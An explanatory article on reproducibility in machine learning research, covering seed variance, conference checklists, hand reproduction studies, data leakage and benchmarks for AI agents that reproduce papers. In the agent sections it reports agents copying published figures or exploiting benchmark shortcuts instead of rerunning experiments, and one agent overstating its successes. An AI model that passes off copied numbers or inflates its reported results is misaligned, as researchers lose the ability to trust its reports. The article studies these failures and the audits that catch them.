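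By this standard, a 0.1-point gain is small no matter how many runs confirm it. With σ = 0.15 and normally distributed scores, B would score higher in only about 68% of pairs, and would need a gain of about 0.14 points to reach 75%. The threshold is a matter of judgement, since a small gain with no drawbacks may still be worth having.

### What the main checklists cover

Conferences use checklists to prompt authors for this information. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Five of the checklist's 16 questions are about repeating experiments. They cover reproducibility in general, data and code, training details, error bars and computing resources. NeurIPS asks authors to report the compute for each run and to disclose whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more compute than the paper reports.

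The questions require authors to explain which sources of variation their error bars cover, such as initialisation or the train/test split, and whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error of the mean. With 36 runs, a standard deviation bar is six times as long as a standard error bar. The questions do not require seed values or a stopping rule.

Earlier wording mentioned seeds more directly. In 2024 ICML, another large conference, asked for error bars "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". NeurIPS used similar words in 2023 and expanded its guidance the next year. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticises this change as "statistics creep", but the added detail is useful because an error bar over seeds and an error bar over test questions measure different things.

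For its January 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked authors how they set their seeds, how many runs each result was based on, and how many hyperparameter values they tried. It also asked for measures of variation and statistical tests of any improvement. For the 2027 conference, AAAI has told reviewers to ignore promises to release code after acceptance.

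The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, 2026) is less strict than AAAI. Its checklist is optional, and its reviewers grade results as convincing, credible or irreproducible. A paper can earn the top grade with a promise to release code on acceptance, which AAAI would disregard.

*reforms* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a claim about the world. For example, a social scientist might use a model's accuracy to argue that children's life outcomes are hard to predict. The published version, *REFORMS* (2024), has 32 items in eight sections, including which population the claim concerns and whether information about the test data leaked into training. Conference checklists often omit the question about population because a paper on a new method may claim only a better score on a benchmark.

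| Checklist | Use | Seeds | Number of runs | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | required | only as a possible source of variation | no direct question | no question |
| AAAI | required | how authors set them | yes | no question |
| IJCAI | optional | no question | no question | no question |
| REFORMS | authors or journals can adopt it | not in its overview | not in its overview | not in its overview |

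All three conferences ask about hyperparameters, and a careful author might list patience and maximum length among them. The choice of checkpoint is easier to miss because many people don't think of it as a hyperparameter. An older list, the *Reproducibility Checklist* that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) used in 2021, came closer to covering this choice by asking for the validation score behind each test result. Another team can use that score to check whether it has kept a comparable checkpoint.

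### What papers leave out

According to *Evaluating the method reproducibility of deep learning models in biodiversity research*, Raff studied 255 machine learning papers and found that when no code was available, the main obstacle to reproducing a result was an insufficient explanation of the method and its implementation.

Omissions also distort comparisons between methods. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) describes how Islam and colleagues found that published results for the same baseline algorithms in reinforcement learning differed widely, partly because papers left out hyperparameters. An author can then make a new method look better by comparing it with a weak version of the baseline, even unintentionally.

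Some information cannot be recovered later. *CuFormer U-Net*, a paper on detecting disease in cucumber leaves, reports one score per method on one fixed data split. The researchers had no repeated runs, standard deviations or predictions for individual images. They had not recorded the CPU or the network's parameter count either, and they removed a chart of model complexity because they could no longer verify it. They propose rerunning every model with five specified seeds. Five runs would reveal large differences between the methods, but with a spread of 0.15 points between runs, they would usually miss a gain of 0.1 points.

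The evidence that checklists help is stronger in other sciences than in machine learning. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from medical research, one from 2006 and one from 2017, in which checklists improved reporting. In machine learning, NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019 together with a policy on sharing code, so later improvements are hard to credit to the checklist alone.

Authors also have little incentive to report everything, because they assess their own papers and, at NeurIPS, answering "no" to a checklist question is generally not grounds for rejection. Running the code is a stronger test. In 2026, the organisers of STAI-X plan to check how many of the figures and tables in accepted papers they can reproduce.

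### An unset seed and a full list of seeds

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter language model to score higher on an automatic measure of tutoring. The measure scores each teaching decision separately, so a lesson gets the highest score by repeating the highest-scoring choice in all five activities. The fine-tuned models did that, but trained educators rated the lessons lower than before.

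The paper lists the optimiser, the constant learning rate, the batch size of one and the 1,767 training steps, and it gives the seed as "Not fixed". The researchers trained each version once, and they acknowledge that no one can repeat the training bit for bit and that small differences between versions may be noise. They released the trained weights so that others can repeat their analyses without retraining.

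This is enough to repeat their main finding. They trained versions with four different sizes of adapter (a small set of added weights), and all four repeated their choices in every case tested. If we treat these as four runs of one procedure, we can be 95% confident that at least 47% of runs would do the same. The true share is probably much higher, because every training example contained the same repetition and the models had nearly memorised the examples. The released weights don't reproduce every output exactly, because the researchers sampled answers to the 589 training cases at a temperature of 0.7 without a fixed seed.

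*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a much fuller record. The study trained probes on 37 checkpoints of a language model to find out when the model starts to represent moral distinctions. Probes are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's hidden values. An appendix lists the seeds for every experiment and where the code sets them. The main runs used seed 42 to split the data, and three repeats used 43, 44 and 45.

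Even this list has a gap, because the probes' initial weights in the main runs had no fixed seed. The paper's table marks them as "unset". Another team can therefore expect to match those results only to within the variation between seeds. The paper also gives a checksum for the data, a command for each main result and the probes' training length of 50 epochs with no early stopping. All the experiments ran on one laptop in about six hours.

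The results of the repeats were more informative than the list of seeds. Across the four seeds, the measured start of moral distinctions that depend on context, such as lying to protect someone versus lying to humiliate them, ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000. The start for grammar, measured with a probe trained on one seed, was step 6,000. With only one seed, the moral distinctions could therefore have appeared to start before or after grammar.

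### Models too costly to train twice

A developer who can afford only one training run can't measure the variation between runs. NeurIPS allows authors to leave out error bars because of the cost of computation. For a new large language model, it asks them to provide either access to the model or a way to reproduce it. Readers who have only access can check the model's scores, but they can't check whether the training method would produce those scores again.

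Researchers can report several cheaper measurements instead, although each misses part of the variation:

| Measurement | What it estimates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs of smaller models | how the procedure varies at those sizes | problems and abilities that appear only at full size |
| Several fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model | variation from fine-tuning | variation from pretraining |
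| Scores of the last checkpoints of one run | roughly how noisy each benchmark is | rare failures, and lasting differences between runs |
| Error bars over test questions | uncertainty from the choice of questions | all variation from training |

The second gap can be large. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, a model's pretraining run mostly determined which prompts it refused, so repeating only the fine-tuning with new seeds would have shown little of the variation in refusals.

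The report on a single large run also needs to include a log of everything the team did by hand, such as restarting from an earlier checkpoint, skipping a batch or lowering the learning rate after a jump in the loss. Someone who follows the published recipe without these changes may get a much worse model. If the developer also releases checkpoints and the exact data order, as Donaghy and colleagues did for OPEN-1B, others can check parts of the run without rerunning all of it.

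When a model is proprietary, even the evaluation may be impossible to repeat. Kapoor and colleagues warn that such models can change without adequate notice. Researchers who use one should record its exact version and the test dates, and keep every output.

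## How is the reproducibility of published results assessed?

With a complete report, other researchers can check a result by rerunning the original code, rebuilding the method from the paper's text, repeating the experiment with new seeds, or repeating it on new data. Each test is generally harder for the result to pass than the one before.

| Check | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
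|---|---|---|
| Rerun the authors' code on their data | the released files produce the published figure | the result may be wrong, or a library, a GPU or a missing file may be to blame |
| Rebuild the method from the text | the description is adequate, and the result doesn't depend on a quirk of the original code | the text may omit a detail, or the new code may contain a mistake |
| Repeat with new seeds | the result was not one lucky run | the method may still beat its rivals, by less than the paper reports |
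| Repeat on new data | the finding holds beyond one data set | the new data may be harder, or of a different kind |

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) add another check on the original data: whether the result survives reasonable changes to the analysis.

A rerun can reproduce a published result that is wrong. Suppose a script computes a mean squared error of 0.09 but labels it "root mean squared error", which should be 0.30. Every rerun will print the published 0.09, and only someone who reads the code or writes their own will notice the mistake.

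Even getting shared code to run is often difficult. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) cites three studies in which researchers tried to run shared code and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the selected work.

### Judging a near miss

Reruns with new seeds rarely hit the published figure exactly, so the checker has to decide how large a gap matters. Suppose that runs of a CIFAR-10 network average 94.4%, with a standard deviation σ of 0.15 points. The authors trained five networks and reported the best. If scores are normally distributed, then

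expected best of k runs = mean + c_k · σ

where c_k is about 0.85 for three runs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The best of five is therefore expected near 94.4 + 1.16 · 0.15 = 94.57%.

Another team now trains one network and gets 94.4%. This is consistent with the paper, because an average run should score 94.4%. A single rerun will fall below the best of five in five cases out of six, since each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest. The rerun does suggest that the published figure is higher than a typical run would achieve. If the paper compared its best of five with a single run of an equally good rival, this selection alone would give its method an expected lead of 0.17 points.

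A fair comparison takes six steps:

1. Find out whether the published figure is one run, an average or the best of several. If the paper doesn't say, ask the authors.
2. Train with at least five new seeds, following the published stopping rule, and keep every run. Compute the mean m and standard deviation s.
3. Work out the range in which a figure of that kind should fall 95% of the time.
4. If the published figure lies inside the range, the reruns are consistent with it. If the range is so wide that it would also include a clearly worse result, add more runs.
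5. If the figure lies outside, look for differences in the data version, software and settings, and ask the authors about them. If the gap remains, report that the figure did not reproduce in this set-up.
6. Rerun the rival method in the same way and compare the means. The conclusion can hold even if the published figure doesn't, and the reverse is also possible.

The answer in step 4 depends heavily on step 1. Here are the ranges for the example, assuming enough reruns to know the mean and standard deviation well:

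| The published figure is | 95% range | Is 94.57% plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| one run | 94.11% to 94.69% | yes |
| the mean of five runs | 94.27% to 94.53% | no, it is too high |
| the best of five runs | 94.39% to 94.79% | yes |

With only five reruns, the ranges must be wider. For a single published run, the range is m ± 2.78 · s · √(1 + 1/5), or 93.94% to 94.86% in this example. A checker who can do only one rerun cannot measure the spread and has to use an estimate from the paper or from similar networks.

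### Papers rebuilt by hand

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the largest study by one person. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement 255 papers, published from 1984 onwards, without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%). He calls this independent reproducibility, though under ACM's definitions it is replicability.

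Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large speed-ups, he required only the right order of magnitude, so a measured speed-up of 300 times could confirm a claimed 700 times. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. By that standard, an accuracy of 85% would confirm a published 94.4%, although the gap is more than 60 times the standard deviation in the example above.

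Raff also succeeded more often when a paper's authors replied to his questions. He wrote to authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 that got a reply, but only one of the other 24. The replies may have supplied missing details, but authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers. Gundersen and colleagues misread this as a rise in the overall rate from 63.5% to 84%, but the higher figure covers only the 26 papers that got a reply.

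A failed attempt to reproduce a paper is weak evidence that the paper is wrong. Raff usually blamed his failures on incomplete explanations and rarely suspected that a result was false. One of his successes took four and a half years of intermittent work, so he would have counted that paper as a failure if he had stopped sooner.

Gundersen and colleagues set out to reproduce results from the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 papers needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get. The team spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, using the original code where they could find it, and did not contact the authors.

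| What the authors shared | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers that shared code and data, compared with 33% of those that shared only data. With so few papers, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%. "Fully reproduced" is also a generous label, because all five papers given it in the top row were judged on only some of their experiments. The team completed every experiment for only three papers, none of which had shared code.

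Problems with data hindered reproduction more than problems with code. In five papers the data set online did not match the one described, and four papers did not explain how the data were split. The team reproduced none of these papers, but it at least partly reproduced all four papers whose code did not specify the random seeds. This is expected if the goal is to reach the same conclusion rather than to get bit-identical results.

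Raff's 63.5% and the 33% for papers that shared only data don't show that reproducibility got worse. Raff chose methods he knew well, many of them for his own software library, and could spend years on a paper. Gundersen's team covered a wider range of topics under a strict time limit.

Other work looks for the causes of poor reproducibility. Gundersen and colleagues cite Henderson and colleagues (2018), who illustrated several practices in reinforcement learning that lead to it. In the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which grew out of an earlier challenge at the ICLR conference, participants choose a published paper and report on their attempt to reproduce it. Because participants choose the papers, their success rate can't be taken as the rate for the whole field. Raff suggested that such projects also record the time spent and the experience of the people involved, so that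 others could tell whether an attempt failed because the paper was hard to reproduce or because too little time was spent on it.

### Errors that survive a rerun

A result can pass several of these checks and still be wrong because of data leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the training procedure. Suppose a study has 50 patients and 10,000 measurements of each, all random noise. The researchers pick the 20 measurements that best match the diagnoses of all 50 patients, then split the patients into a training set and a test set. Because the test patients' diagnoses were used to choose the measurements, a classifier will appear to predict those diagnoses much better than chance.

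Duplicates also cause leakage. If a tenth of the test items are also in the training set, a network may get all of those right. If it gets 80% of the others right, it scores 82%.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews from many fields that found leakage and related errors. Reviewers found problems in all 62 radiology papers, all 17 satellite imaging papers, 48 of 71 clinical epidemiology papers and 11 of 58 software engineering papers. These figures don't show which field is worst, because the reviewers chose papers in different ways and looked for different errors. Some reviews give only the number of flawed papers, without the number examined.

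If information from the test data leaked into training, rerunning the code repeats the leak, even with a different seed. Reimplementing the method exposes the leak only if the new code handles the data differently. The surest test is to collect new examples and run the already trained network on them. Repeating the whole procedure on a new data set is less reliable, because a procedure that uses all the data to choose input features before splitting it will leak again.

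### What benchmarks for AI agents measure

AI agents, which are language models that can write code and run commands, now do some of this checking. The two best-known benchmarks test agents on different parts of the work.

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether an agent can rerun existing code. It has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a short guide, and has to install the software, run the experiment and answer questions about the results. When the benchmark came out, the best agent scored 60% on the easiest level.

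*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a paper from scratch. It uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, whose authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best agent in the first tests, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%, below researchers with machine learning PhDs. The score measures how much of the graded work an agent completed, so 21% doesn't mean that it reproduced one paper in five. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it, so a high score can't show that any result reproduces.

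Agents have since solved CORE-Bench. In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) still listed GPT-5 at 26.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 35.6% on the hardest level. By June 2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reported 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 97.4% for several other agents on a corrected version with 39 tasks. Scores depended heavily on the scaffold, the software through which a model runs commands. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another.

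A perfect score on CORE-Bench shows that an agent can rerun code that works. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark draws its tasks from a website of packaged projects, which favours papers that were already reproducible.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in *RECLAIM* for papers chosen without that filter. They selected one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and gave four agents one attempt each. The table shows the best agent in each group.

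| What the authors released | Best agent | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| No weights, so the agent had to train the model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best agents of late 2026 would probably do better. Training an agent for this work also helps. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026) trained a fairly small model (27 billion parameters) to replicate papers, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not trained on.

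Failed attempts in the *RECLAIM* tests used only 29% of their budget on average, so lack of computing power was not the main problem. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent's main error was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the published figure by more than the permitted tolerance. No person had reproduced the same results on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell which of these misses were the agents' mistakes and which were due to the seed or hardware. CORE-Bench deals with this problem by accepting answers within a 95% prediction interval, much like the range for a single run in the example above.

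Agents can save time even when people remain in charge. Nadgir and colleagues had five evaluators work on 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Sessions without an agent took about 2.1 times as long. The agent did all the work in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions. The trial measured speed but had no verified answers to check the results against.

### Did the agent repeat the method?

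An agent that has the paper can look up the expected number, so a matching number doesn't prove that the agent reproduced the result. In the original CORE-Bench, 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file that came with the code. Nadgir and colleagues point out that such flaws were hard to find while agents were too weak to exploit them.

In one run, GPT-5.4 couldn't reach its data because of broken links in the file system. It searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a figure from a different experiment. The answer was wrong, but if the agent had copied the right figure, a grader who looked only at the answer would have passed it.

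Salunkhe and colleagues therefore had another language model trace every reported number back to the command that produced it. The agents claimed 128 reproductions, and this audit confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overcounted its successes, claiming 43 when the audit found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, claiming 19 when the audit found 27. Human graders mostly agreed with the audit, with an F1 score of 0.82 for the verdict "reproduced", where 1 would be perfect agreement.

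Copying was the main failure in nine of the 400 runs. Agents more often ran the wrong experiment (46 runs) or measured the wrong released model or file (38 runs). The worry about copying is justified, but checking only for copied numbers would miss most of the false claims.

A checker can make it harder for an agent to copy results by deleting saved results before the agent starts, or by asking for a number that the paper doesn't contain, such as the accuracy with a new seed. If accuracy on 10,000 test items has a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across runs, two independent runs will have exactly the same score only about 2% of the time, so an exact match after changing the seed suggests that the agent copied the figure or that the seed doesn't control the run. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, instead make the agent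 record evidence for each claim as it works.

An agent may also reach the right number by writing its own program instead of using the released code. This is legitimate, but it tests the paper's description of the method, not the code. It is also less reliable. In the CORE-Bench runs that Nadgir and colleagues analysed, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the original code and 68% of the time when they abandoned it and wrote their own.

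Released code may not follow the published method either. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Of these, 87 had released code, but the agent found the code for every result it traced in only 8 papers. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between the paper and the program. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect. If the code differs from the method the paper describes, reproducing the result exactly can't confirm the paper's explanation of it.

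### Checking a whole conference

The largest automated effort so far ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes a challenge in which participants chose papers from that year's ICML, had their own coding agents try to reproduce them, and published a log of each attempt. An automated judge then assessed the logs claim by claim.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23%, it found at least one claim that a reproduction attempt had contradicted or that remained in dispute.

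The other 88% did not all fail. The papers averaged about 16 claims each, and many checks were inconclusive because files were missing or the agent had tested the claim only on a small scale. For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. Some of the contradictions were real, including a flawed theorem and a loss function that differed between the paper and the code. Others were mistakes by the checkers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes one case in which the organisers withdrew a finding against a paper because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

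Dong and colleagues ran a smaller check at STAI-X 2026 with the authors' help. Their agents had up to 30 minutes for each of 133 figures and tables in 36 papers, and obtained fresh output for 48. The agents judged that 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks needed no action from the authors, for example because the full experiment took too long or the data were private. Three of the 48 successful checks needed a correction or explanation. After human review, the organisers raised 20 problems in ten papers with their authors. The organisers eventually closed all 20, although some results were still not fully reproduced.

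### Which papers, and whose threshold

Every reproducibility rate depends on which papers the checkers chose. Highly cited papers and papers with working code may be better than average. Checkers also tend to leave out the experiments that need the most computation. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded any that needed more than 96 hours on one H100 GPU, and Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that required a computing cluster.

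The measured reproduction rate also depends on the mix of papers. *RECLAIM* has about equal numbers of papers in its three groups, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27% of them overall. Papers without code were much rarer in the larger sample from which the benchmark came. Weighting the groups by their shares in that sample raises the agent's rate to about 30%.

The same paper can count as reproduced or not, depending on the definition of success. Suppose a paper makes ten claims, each based on one experiment, and a check confirms eight and contradicts two. Raff would count the paper as reproduced because at least 75% of its claims held. Gundersen's team would call it a partial success. Under the ICML challenge's criteria, it would not be fully reproduced and would fall in the 23% with a contradicted or disputed claim. In *RECLAIM*, the outcome would depend on whether the one result selected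 for checking was among the eight.

The verdict can also depend on who sets the threshold. Raff chose the papers, wrote the code and judged the results alone. Authors know their work best but have an interest in the outcome, and their statements affect how others judge it. When Dong and colleagues withheld the authors' completed checklists, the share of results their agents flagged for action rose from 58% to 72%. Checkers can have an interest too, as in the ICML challenge, which offered a prize for the best falsification. One safeguard is to fix the claim, the measure and the tolerance before the first run, as Salunkhe and colleagues did, so that nobody can adjust the threshold to fit the result.
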